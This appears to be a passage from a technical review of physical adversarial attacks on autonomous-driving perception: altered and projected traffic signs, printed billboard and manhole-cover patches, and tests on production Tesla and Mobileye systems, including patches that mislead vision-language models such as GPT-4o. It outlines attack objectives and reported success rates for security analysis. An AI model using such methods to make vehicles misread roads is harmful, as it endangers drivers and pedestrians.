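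Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, applied this idea to real road signs. Their algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), searches for the δ that minimizes a sum of three terms:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x + T(M·δ)), y*)]

The mask M is a grid of zeros and ones with the same dimensions as the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by M erases the change wherever the grid has a zero, which keeps the pattern on the sign. The mask also let the researchers give the pattern an inconspicuous outline that resembled graffiti.

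The first term, ‖M·δ‖, penalizes the size of the change. Its weight λ sets the balance between a faint pattern and an effective one.

To calculate the non-printability score (NPS), the program takes each color in the pattern, multiplies together that color's distances from all the colors the printer can produce, then adds up the products. A printable color contributes zero because one of its distances is zero. If a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1), a middle gray of 0.5 would add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

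The last term is the expected loss, averaged over photographs x of the sign taken from different distances and angles and in different light, along with synthetic changes in cropping and brightness. T now stands for the step that aligns the pattern with the sign, so that the pattern rotates with it. Eykholt and colleagues included real photographs because they expected purely synthetic transformations, like those in the original EOT work, to miss some physical effects.

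### Laboratory and drive-by results

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two classifiers they had built, with full access to the weights. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American signs with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN used the German benchmark, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and reached 95.7%. In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 meters). In the drive-by test, they filmed from a car approaching from about 250 feet (76 meters) away at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

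| Altered sign | Classifier | Intended reading | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a printed poster | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
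| Right-turn sign under a printed poster | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.3% | not reported |

Both classifiers were small even for their time, and 15 positions make a small sample. Even if the positions were independent trials, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The classifier gave "speed limit 45" an average probability of about 0.81 for the poster, but only 0.37 to 0.79 for the abstract stickers.

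The researchers cropped every image by hand to match the ones used to compute the pattern. When they cropped at random instead, the abstract stickers produced the intended wrong reading in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but still caused a wrong reading of some kind in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

A sign classifier can also mistake other objects for traffic signs. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes advertisements and logos altered so that a classifier took them for particular traffic signs, with success rates above 95% in both virtual and drive-by tests. A closed label set makes this easier because the classifier has no label for a logo.

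### The dispute over detectors

Three months after their first paper, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which tested two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 images and videos shared by Eykholt's group. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph from the RP2 paper. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

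Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. A tight crop, resized to 32 by 32 pixels, removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the classifier receives the image. A detector has to place its own box and never does so exactly, so the pattern's position in the box varies slightly. YOLO also uses features from outside the box, so the rest of the scene can affect the label.

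The random-crop test partly supports this explanation, since the rate of intended readings fell, but most of the errors remained, so cropping can't account for all of them. The detectors' success also has a simpler explanation. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their patterns on small classifiers, so the test on YOLO and Faster R-CNN was a transfer attack on networks of a very different design. A failed transfer is weak evidence about whether a pattern computed on the detector itself would work. The paper claimed only that nobody had yet shown such a pattern.

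Within two months, in December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* patterns that did fool both detectors, including on physical objects, although the changes had to be large. Many researchers still considered detectors the harder target. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) gives the usual reason: a detector evaluates thousands of candidate boxes, and the attacker has to defeat all those that cover the object. As late as November 2019, the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cited several works as evidence that altered road signs were not yet dangerous to detectors.

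### Later attacks on detectors

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) reported trials at up to 25 meters. They used YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN to compute patterns, then filmed the patterns with phones in sun and under cloud, at angles of up to 60 degrees. The hiding attack, which prevented detection of a stop sign, worked better from afar, succeeding in an average of 89% of frames at 20 to 25 meters and 70% at 10 to 15 meters. The appearing attack, a poster that was detected as a stop sign, worked better close up. On a cloudy day it succeeded in over 98% of frames between 5 and 10 meters.

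The hiding attack on YOLO v3 succeeded in 92.4% of frames indoors but 53% outdoors. Taking the sign off its pole raised the outdoor rate to 76.6%, which suggests that the detector used the pole to help recognize the sign. Segmentation networks similarly rely on parked cars to recognize a sidewalk. An indoor test of a sign without its pole can therefore make an attack look much stronger than it would be on a street.

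In tests from a moving car, both attacks succeeded in 60% to 81% of frames, with little difference between 6 and 30 km/h. How well an attack transferred to other detectors depended heavily on the model used to compute it. Patterns computed on Faster R-CNN to hide a sign worked on other detectors in 58% to 78% of outdoor frames, while those computed on YOLO v3 mostly worked in less than 20%. Mask R-CNN missed the real sign in about a tenth of outdoor frames but reported the false one in 56%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is especially sensitive to stop signs, which would make real ones harder to hide from it and false ones easier to get it to report.

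In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested speed limit signs on a newer detector, YOLO v5, which they trained on 50 types of Chinese signs. They recorded more than 100,000 frames at distances of up to 30 meters. They tried to hide a 40 sign, create a false 5 sign, make the detector read the 40 as anything else, and make it read the 40 specifically as 60. The table gives their results for YOLO v5, recorded from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h, and for four other detectors, tested on the same patterns in separate recordings taken from straight ahead.

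| Aim | YOLO v5, moving car | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the 40 sign | 96.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 71.0% | 97.6% |
| Create a false 5 sign | 60.5% | 54.7% | 28.2% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Any wrong reading of 40 | 90.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| Read 40 as 60 | 92.9% | 58.6% | 46.4% | 2.0% | 0% |

A detector approaching an altered sign may fail to recognize it in nearly every frame if the attacker computed the pattern on that detector, contrary to the claim that it will recognize the sign in most frames. The transfer results are more reassuring for a car whose software the attacker doesn't know. Hiding the sign worked on every model, but changing the reading from 40 to 60 failed almost completely on two of the four. Jia and colleagues explain that hiding a sign only requires removing its features, while producing a chosen false reading also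 requires imitating the features of another sign. They trained all five detectors on the same images, which probably helped the patterns transfer. A manufacturer's training images would be different. Jia's group and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also report fooling the sign recognition of cars on the market.

The rates differed widely between conditions, which the averages don't show. In sunshine and from straight ahead, YOLO v5 read the 40 sign as 60 in 54% of frames at 20 to 25 meters but in only 3% at 25 to 30 meters. Mounting the same sign at another height changed some rates by more than 40 percentage points.

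### From frames to decisions

A per-frame success rate doesn't show what a car would do. At 30 km/h, a car covers the last 25 meters before a sign in 3 seconds, enough time for a camera taking 30 frames a second to record about 90 frames. Zhao and colleagues' hiding attack succeeded in 72% of frames at this speed on a straight road. At that rate, the detector would still find the stop sign in about 25 of the 90 frames. A system with spatial memorization keeps the sign in memory after detecting it, so those 25 frames could be enough to defeat the attack. The successes may also cluster. In most of their outdoor tests, the researchers found a run of 100 frames, recorded from more than 10 meters away, in which the detector was wrong at least 93% of the time.

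A false reading has to last long enough to pass the system's checks. The road-works prototype described earlier accepts a limit only if at least 80% of the tracked frames agree. If the wrong readings were spread evenly, that rule would accept the false 60 seen in 93% of frames on YOLO v5 but reject the one seen in 59% on Faster R-CNN. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), which examined detectors combined with object tracking, likewise concluded that tracking makes attacks harder but carefully made patterns can still succeed.

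### Changes made by light

Light can alter a camera's image of a sign without anyone touching the sign. The brightness a camera records is roughly the light falling on a surface multiplied by the fraction the surface reflects. A shadow reduces the light on part of the sign, and a projector or laser increases it. In both cases, the attacker tries to create an edge or shape that changes the network's output.

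How much a projector changes a sign's appearance depends on the light already falling on the sign. If the projector adds as much light as the sign receives at dusk, the lit part becomes twice as bright. In daylight a hundred times stronger, the same projector makes it only 1% brighter. Shadows have the opposite limitation, since they are sharp in full sun and almost vanish under cloud. People can't see infrared light, but many camera sensors respond to it unless a filter blocks it, so an infrared reflection may brighten part of the sign for the camera while a driver sees nothing unusual.

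*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) notes that light-based attacks leave no trace but need costly equipment and suitable surroundings, and that they are much less effective against defenses that check the optical properties of the image. Jia and colleagues report that an early projector study took place indoors.

Ordinary light can also disrupt a printed pattern. In night tests by Jia and colleagues, reflections from direct lighting covered part of the pattern. The rate of wrong readings fell below 60% when the sign was straight ahead at 15 to 20 meters, and the change from 40 to 60 almost always failed within 10 meters. The false 5 sign also did badly within 10 meters but worked best of all at night from 10 to 20 meters, so darkness alone does not protect against altered signs.

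### Edge patches and other work of 2025

Recent research has focused on making changes harder for people to notice. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses text-to-image models. Ji and colleagues instead alter only the edge of the sign and leave the digits or symbol uncovered. Their objective combines an EOT loss with penalties for differences in color and texture between the patch and its surroundings.

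The researchers tested the patches on four classifiers with accuracies of 96.8% to 99.4%. The test set had 265 images from 53 classes, and all four networks had classified every image correctly before the attack. They report a success rate of up to 90%, defined as the share of attacked images that fool the network within a set number of training rounds. The rate therefore seems to apply to image files, not printed signs.

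For the physical test, they printed altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from several distances and angles, and cropped the photographs before classifying them. They report that the patches stayed effective in these conditions. An A4 sheet is only 21 centimeters wide, so it suits short distances. At 5 meters, it appears about as large as a 60-centimeter sign at 14 meters.

The classifiers receive images of 128 by 128 pixels. With the example camera, a 60-centimeter sign is that wide only when the car is about 10 meters away. At 50 meters the sign is 26 pixels across, and a narrow band along its edge may be about one pixel wide and blend with the background. The images are also already cropped to the sign, which a detector in a car would have to locate first. The test therefore supports a claim about classifiers given a good close view, but it doesn't show whether a detector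 in a moving car would misread the sign, or whether the patch would work early enough in the approach to matter.

### Altered signs compared with naturally damaged ones

An attack's success rate means little without the error rate for an unaltered sign. In the 2017 tests by Lu and colleagues, YOLO missed 67% of the L-BFGS prints at 1.5 meters, but it also missed 72% of the clean prints, so the misses aren't evidence that the attack worked. Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same position. In their drive-by test, the classifier read the clean sign correctly in every frame. When Zhao's group tested the SSD detector, they used only video from the last 12.5 meters because SSD couldn't find even a clean stop sign beyond 15 meters.

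Comparing an altered sign with a clean one shows that the alteration caused the error, but not that the optimized pattern mattered, since any sticker hides part of the sign. A fuller comparison would include the same sign with a random pattern of equal size, a control like the one Shekhar and colleagues used for segmentation. The road-sign trials mainly compared altered signs with clean ones, so their results don't show how many of the errors would also have occurred with random stickers, faded paint, snow or leaves.

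When an altered sign produces the false reading an attacker chose, chance is an unlikely explanation. LISA-CNN had 17 classes. If a random sticker made it misread the stop sign in every frame and the errors were spread evenly over the 16 wrong classes, "speed limit 45" would appear in about 6% of frames. The optimized stickers produced it in 84.8%. Real errors favor some classes over others, but the gap is large. This argument doesn't apply to attacks that hide a sign from a detector, because anything that covers enough of the sign can do that.

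Recordings of ordinary traffic show roughly how often systems fail on signs that nobody has deliberately altered. In the tests described earlier, the digit-based system of Moutarde and colleagues missed about 10% of speed signs and misread under 1%, while the road-works prototype, with its strict checks, missed almost half and misread none. Neither test measured the effects of fading, snow or leaves separately, and the 2009 system long predates current networks.

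In both tests, missed signs greatly outnumbered wrong readings. This fits Jia and colleagues' explanation, since dirt or a branch hides features of a sign but rarely adds those of another number. Natural obstructions also don't depend on transfer between models. A pattern computed on one detector may not fool another, but snow that covers both digits hides them from every camera and from the driver.

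## Physical trials with printed patches in the scene

An attacker can also leave the sign alone and put a printed patch elsewhere in the camera's view, such as on a billboard or the road. A patch on a billboard has to change the labels the model assigns to things the patch doesn't cover. Digital tests have shown that this is possible, but a printed patch has to work at changing distances and in light the attacker doesn't control.

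### From image files to a simulator

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) describe *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* as the first exhaustive study of such patches for driving. They attacked three fast networks, ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, in Cityscapes images and then in the driving simulator CARLA. They also tested the slower PSPNet on Cityscapes and printed one patch for a test on a real street.

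Their optimization ignores the pixels under the patch and divides the rest into those the network still labels correctly and those it already gets wrong. Each group has its own gradient g, which the program scales to length one before combining them:

step direction = γ × g(correct) / ‖g(correct)‖ + (1 − γ) × g(wrong) / ‖g(wrong)‖

The weight γ is the share of pixels that the network still classifies correctly. When 80% are correct, the correct pixels get a weight of 0.8 and the wrong ones get 0.2, and the weights shift toward the wrong pixels as the attack succeeds. With this rule, an attack on ICNet converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while an attack using ordinary cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

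The researchers made two kinds of patch from 250 training images. One used expectation over transformation (EOT), with added noise, small shifts in position and size changes of up to 20%. The other always had the same size and position. The table gives the mIoU on the Cityscapes validation images for patches of 200 by 400 pixels, which cover 3.8% of each image.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch with EOT | Patch without EOT |
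|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 67% | 50% | 45% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 61% | 29% | 21% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 71% | 59% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 73% | 23% | 0% |

The patches without EOT did more damage because they were optimized for only one view. PSPNet did worst, perhaps because of its wide receptive field. A larger patch with EOT, 300 by 600 pixels, reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 1%, while DDRNet still scored 45%.

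In CARLA, the researchers put 3.75-by-7.5-meter patches on three virtual billboards. They also introduced a scene-specific attack, which uses the exact camera and billboard positions from the simulator to compute how the patch will look in each training image. The figures below are averages over the three scenes.

| Network | Random patch | Without EOT | With EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
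| ICNet | 59.3% | 59.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| BiSeNet | 50.3% | 49.3% | 46.7% | 44.7% |
| DDRNet | 59.3% | 59.0% | 52.0% | 51.3% |

The patches made without EOT had the strongest effect in image files but almost none on a billboard that the car approached. Even the scene-specific patches lowered the networks' scores by only 3 to 8 points on average. The largest drop in any scene was 13 points, for BiSeNet at one billboard and DDRNet at another.

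Part of this decline may come from how the score is calculated. The researchers kept the Cityscapes class list for CARLA, although some of its classes never appear there and usually score zero with or without a patch. If 5 of the 19 classes always scored zero, an average loss of 10 points on the other 14 would lower the mIoU by only 7.4 points.

### The poster on the street

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues took 1,000 pictures with a dashboard camera and used them to optimize a patch against ICNet. They printed the patch as a 1-by-2-meter poster, along with a random pattern of the same size for comparison. The optimized poster changed the labels in a considerable area around it, whereas the random one did not. Parts of the scene farther from the poster kept their labels.

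This stage has no mIoU because the streets had no correct labels. *Supplementary material for the paper “Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation”* (2022) explains that the researchers computed the patch using ICNet's own output on the unaltered pictures in place of labels. The outdoor result therefore consists of example images, and the number of points by which the effect shrank between the simulator and the street is unknown.

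The poster's size is probably a large part of the explanation. Its area was 2 square meters, compared with 28 for the patches in CARLA. With the example camera used earlier, a 2-meter-wide poster appears 440 pixels wide at 10 meters but only 147 at 30 meters. If the optimization used the same range of scaling as on Cityscapes, it prepared the 400-pixel-wide pattern for widths of 320 to 480 pixels. The poster appears at those widths when it is between about 14 and 9 meters from this camera. A car at 50 km/h crosses that range in a third of a second.

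Light and color also differ outdoors. According to the supplement, the patches computed on Cityscapes have unrealistic brightness and colors for their surroundings, and the researchers gave printability no weight in their calculations. They penalized abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, which they found crucial for a patch to work in the real world. They couldn't use the scene-specific attack on the street because they lacked the geometric data it needs.

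The paper concludes that the weak outdoor effect casts doubt on the practical relevance of such attacks. The supplement is more cautious. It notes that the poster was kept smaller than many legal billboards to save money, and that a patch of this kind could be an actual threat.

### Two patches and a chosen label

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) extended the work to two patches at once in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*. On Cityscapes, dividing the same total area between two patches usually made the attack stronger. One large patch reduced ICNet's mIoU to 43%, while two smaller ones reduced it to 21%. This may be because each patch mainly affects its own surroundings, so two can reach more of the scene. At the two smaller sizes, however, a single patch did more damage to BiSeNet.

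The researchers also tried to control which wrong label the network gave. They computed pairs of patches for one image at a time, to make the network label road as sidewalk. This lowered the road's IoU from 97% to about zero on DDRNet, but only from 96% to 81% on ICNet. A real attack needs one pattern that works in many images, which was harder to achieve. A pair meant to work in many images lowered the road's IoU to 12% on DDRNet, 37% on BiSeNet and 94% on ICNet. When the aim was to make pedestrians disappear, their IoU on DDRNet fell only from 89% to 88%.

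Rossolini's group attributes the difficulty of erasing pedestrians to how much their position and appearance vary, while the road is in much the same place in every driving image. Traffic signs also vary in position, so they may be similarly hard to erase with a patch elsewhere in the scene, but these experiments did not target signs.

In the follow-up, the researchers measured the street poster's effect by covering the poster with white pixels in each frame, running ICNet again and counting how many labels outside the poster differed. In the earlier frames of the approach, under 15% of those labels differed. In an image of Cityscapes size, a 60-centimeter round sign at 25 meters covers about 0.1% of the pixels, so even a change of a few percent could include every sign in view, or only patches of pavement.

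Rossolini and colleagues also tested an alarm that adds up unusually strong activity inside the network. On digital images, one threshold separated all the patched images from the clean ones for BiSeNet. An attacker who knew about the alarm could evade it, but mostly with patches that did little harm. For the outdoor test, the researchers used a more sensitive threshold that flagged 1% of clean calibration images. The alarm caught the poster in two late frames but missed it in an earlier frame where several areas had changed. At 17 frames a second, a 1% false alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every six seconds if the errors were independent.

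### A manhole cover on the road

A patch on the road can do harm if the car mistakes the patch itself for an obstacle, even if it doesn't affect how the car perceives distant objects. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a pattern that resembles a manhole cover to attack two networks at once, the segmentation network DDRNet and MonoDepth2, which estimates distances from a single image. They optimized the pattern so that MonoDepth2 would estimate it to be very close and DDRNet would label it as something like a wall, person or vehicle. Another term in the objective keeps the pattern similar to photographs of real manhole covers.

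In CARLA images, the pattern caused an average distance error of 43%. The area with an error above 25% was more than twice as large as the patch. The table shows the segmentation results, including those for a patch made with Nesti's published code.

| Pattern on the road | Road pixels under the patch with a wrong label | All road with a wrong label, as a multiple of the patch's area |
|---|---|---|
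| Ordinary manhole cover or random pattern | 0% | 0 |
| Patch by the method of Nesti and colleagues | 40% | 0.95 |
| Adversarial manhole cover | 96% | 1.02 |

The manhole cover's success rate of 96% is far higher than the older method's, but the two methods have different aims. Nesti's method ignores the pixels under the patch, while the manhole attack counts only those. The older patch corrupted an area outside itself of about 0.55 times its own size, compared with 0.06 for the manhole cover (the second column minus the first). The manhole pattern is therefore good at passing for an obstacle but has little effect on the labels around it.

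The training program placed the manhole cover 1.8 to 2.6 meters from the camera. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.6 meters in less than 0.2 seconds, so an error at that distance would come too late to affect its braking much. In the placement tests, the depth error fell from 48% to 25% as the researchers moved the cover farther away, although the segmentation attack still worked at nearly all positions. Suryanto and colleagues also report success with a simulated car approaching the cover. A simulator doesn't reproduce the wear, dirt and reflections of a real road surface, which may matter more for a pattern that traffic drives over than for one on a billboard.

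### Patches on networks they were not made for

In the 2025 comparison of seven segmentation networks described earlier, a patch made for one network barely affected the others. Shekhar and colleagues also used a form of EOT, but they applied the changes of view to the street image and then pasted in the patch unchanged, so the optimization didn't account for how the patch's appearance changes as a car approaches.

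Nesti's group had found that patches with twice the area transferred somewhat more on Cityscapes. The random-patch baselines in this table come from their main experiment.

| Network under attack | Random patch | Patch made for this network | Patches made for the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 67% | 50% | 62% to 65% |
| BiSeNet | 61% | 29% | 54% to 58% |
| DDRNet | 71% | 59% | 62% to 67% |
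| PSPNet | 73% | 23% | 67% to 69% |

The patches made for ICNet and BiSeNet lowered DDRNet's mIoU about three quarters as much as DDRNet's own did. But with those patches, the average share of each class's pixels that DDRNet labeled correctly fell by only one point, so the mIoU may exaggerate the transfer. In CARLA, no patch made for another network lowered the mIoU by more than about one point. Nesti and colleagues regard the poor transfer as a promising result for defenders.

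All these patches came from a single source network, but *PhysPatch* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can gain by using several. It attacks vision-language models that can describe a driving scene or suggest what to do. The software uses GPT-4o to choose a plausible surface for the patch, then adjusts the patch's shape and content to make the features that several image encoders extract from the scene resemble those of a target image, such as one with a stop sign.

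The researchers tested the stop-sign attack on 992 street images that contained no stop sign. It succeeded in 40.3% of cases with GPT-4o, 38.4% with LLaVA, 37.2% with Llama 3.2, 26.1% with GPT-4.1, 15.4% with Qwen2.5-VL 72B and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Two older patch methods succeeded in at most 8.8% of cases on any of these models. The attackers had no access to the target models' weights, so all these successes depended on transfer.

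The success rates were measured on image files, with each patch fitted to a particular picture, whereas a car's view changes continuously. The targets were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, and Guo and colleagues left out models built for driving, such as DriveLM, because they considered them too specialized for a general evaluation. The results therefore don't give a success rate for a driving system, but they weaken the argument that cars are safe because patches transfer poorly between segmentation networks. A patch optimized against several segmentation networks at once might transfer better than the ones described above.

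### Harder to corrupt, or less often attacked?

Two surveys summarize Nesti's results similarly. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) describes the segmentation networks as not easily corrupted, in contrast to classification and detection networks. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) notes that the attack became much weaker in the real world.

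Segmentation might be harder to attack, plausibly because a patch has to change thousands of separate labels to remove a pedestrian from a label map, and the labels far from the patch depend mostly on pixels it doesn't cover. To hide a sign from a detector, a patch only has to suppress the boxes around one object. The failure of the universal patches against pedestrians and the limited area that the poster affected on the street both fit this explanation.

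But the comparison with detection is unfair to attacks on segmentation, because Nesti's patches were beside the objects they had to affect, while in the trials with altered signs the pattern was usually on the object itself. Segmentation can also fail when the pattern is on its target. In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), researchers computed a patch in simulation, printed it and attached it to a real cylinder, which the network then labeled as a cube. They photographed ten arrangements of simple shapes from ten angles each, so the result is evidence about segmentation in general and not about streets.

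The evidence from street tests that segmentation is robust comes from one research group, which attacked one network with a small poster. Object detectors were also considered robust in 2017, until stronger attacks fooled them. The outdoor result suggests that it is hard to use a small poster to change labels far away from it, but it doesn't establish that segmentation in general is more robust than detection.

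An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a detector and a segmentation network the same encoder and training images. Researchers would then use printed patches to try to make both networks miss the same parked car on a closed road. The detector would count as missing the car if it drew no box that overlapped the car by at least half, and the segmentation network would count as missing it if it labeled less than half of the car's pixels as car. Each patch would have the same area and number of optimization steps. The patch would be on the car in half of the trials and beside it in the other half, with random patches as a control in both positions.

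The researchers would then repeat the trials with more optimization and with patches computed on several networks. They would also need different streets and weather, since *AdvScene* (2026) rightly treats robustness across scenes as part of evaluating a patch. They would need about 90 separate approaches for each condition to tell a success rate of 70% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards. The approaches must be separate because frames from the same approach are not independent.

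If segmentation remained harder to fool than detection in both positions, however much the patches were optimized, the likely reason would be the task itself. If more optimization closed the gap, the earlier attacks would have been too weak. If the gap appeared only for patches beside the car, the earlier difference would have come from where the patches were placed, not from the choice between segmentation and detection.

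## Tests on production cars

Outsiders can't record what a production car's network outputs for each frame. They can see only which sign appears on the display and whether the car changes speed. A test on such a car therefore measures the whole system, including any memory, map or cruise control connected to the camera.

### A 35 sign read as 85

The best-known test appears in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which reports 18 months of work by the computer security company McAfee. The researchers began with a webcam and their own sign classifier. The classifier still read a 35 mph sign correctly when they covered part of it or placed stickers at random, but it read 45 when they placed stickers in computed positions. They then tested altered signs on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which used a Mobileye camera system with an EyeQ3 chip. The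 cars read the sign as 85, even after the researchers had reduced the stickers to a single strip of black tape that lengthened the middle stroke of the 3.

By then the tape simply made the 3 look more like an 8, and was no longer a pattern computed on another model. The cars read the sign as 85, whereas the reading in the published webcam examples was 45. The test shows that a small change to a digit's shape can cause a serious misreading, but it is weak evidence that adversarial patterns transfer to production cars.

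After the misreading, the Tesla accelerated only when the driver double-tapped a lever to set the cruise control to the detected limit. The car then sped up toward 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. The demonstration ended at 50 mph, according to *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla* (Stumpf, 2020). The researchers told The Register (2020) that a driver would probably notice the acceleration and brake.

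Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to drive autonomously. The company added that self-driving cars would also use other data, such as crowdsourced maps, according to *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020). Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*.

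McAfee also tried a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera and could not reproduce the misreading, but describes this test as very limited. The newer system may have had a better network, a different prior or some other check, and one failed attempt doesn't show which. Other car brands used the EyeQ3 too, but Stumpf found no sign that anyone had run the test on them. The finding therefore covers two models from one manufacturer, both with the same chip.

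### Possible reasons for the 85

A digits-only prior could explain the misreading, as in the earlier example where a mask turned B5 into 85, but nobody outside the company knows whether the EyeQ3 used one. In FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020), research team leader Steve Povolny calls the system "completely proprietary" and says he can't explain why the driver had to engage the cruise control at a particular point.

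At least two other designs would give the same result. A classifier with a closed label set would have an entry for 85 but none for B5. A recognizer with no restriction on its output might also have read 85, if the tape made the character look more like an 8 than a 3 or a B. Mobileye's claim that people could misread the sign fits this second explanation, but McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration. Neither company supported its claim with a count of how people read the sign.

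The result is better evidence about whether the system considered how common each speed limit is. A limit of 85 mph is very rare in the United States, so a strong prior for common limits would have favored 35. Either the system had no such prior or the image outweighed it.

A test sign with a clearly printed letter in place of the first digit would narrow down the explanations. If the car still displayed a number, its software must restrict the output in some way, but the test would not show whether it uses a character mask or a fixed list of signs.

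### Signs made of light

A false sign can be an image rather than a physical object. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, and a Tesla Model X with two generations of hardware. They inserted a stop sign into a few frames of an advertisement on a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye device issued false notifications. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot* describes earlier tests at night, in which a projected road sign caused the Mobileye device to give the driver the wrong speed limit.

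According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, the researchers said Mobileye told them this was not a vulnerability, because the system had been shown an image of a street sign and was right to accept it. Tesla declined to comment, partly because some of the tests used an experimental stop-sign function. Mobileye's answer is reasonable for the recognizer alone, since it identified the picture correctly. But a driver needs to know about signs that apply to the road, and the device didn't distinguish them from pictures of signs.

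### Three published attacks on four cars

Each of these tests covered one or two systems. Most researchers who had designed printed patches and posters to attack sign recognition had not tested them on production cars. Of the six such attacks that Wang and colleagues list, only two had been tested on a commercial car, each on a single model.

Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't name the cars but say that all four are among five models, the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests. These were a version of RP2 adapted to detectors and the attacks by Zhao's group and Jia's group, all from the research described earlier.

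Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks because none of the three groups had released its code. On the original target models, the rebuilt versions succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain failed attacks on the cars. They computed each pattern once on YOLO v5 and once on Faster R-CNN, then tried it on the cars as a black-box transfer attack.

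Two of the cars recognized stop signs and three recognized a 25 mph sign, making five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two source models, there were 30 combinations. The researchers drove toward each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, starting about 50 meters away on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed it, that is, before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

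The table shows how many of the two patterns for each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, 25 mph | Car 3, 25 mph | Car 4, 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Zhao's group | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Jia's group | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

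Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful patterns hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed in every run.

The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% is partly due to how the researchers measured success. The original papers mostly averaged it over individual frames, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. An average over combinations also understates the danger to the owner of Car 2, because an attacker needs only one pattern that works, and two of the six stop-sign patterns worked on that car every time.

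An attack's success on research models poorly predicted its success on these cars. RP2 had the lowest reported transfer rate but hid a sign from Car 2. The attack with the highest rate failed on every car tested, although Jia's group had used it successfully on a car of an undisclosed model.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with traffic sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes every car sold by the five brands on their list, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. If the untested brand was Toyota, the other four would account for about 19%. Even that share would be right only if all models of a brand recognize signs in the same way.

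### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues investigated why so many attacks failed and found that most of the cars used spatial memorization, in which a car stores a detected sign until it has passed the sign's location. They parked each car and displayed a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been.

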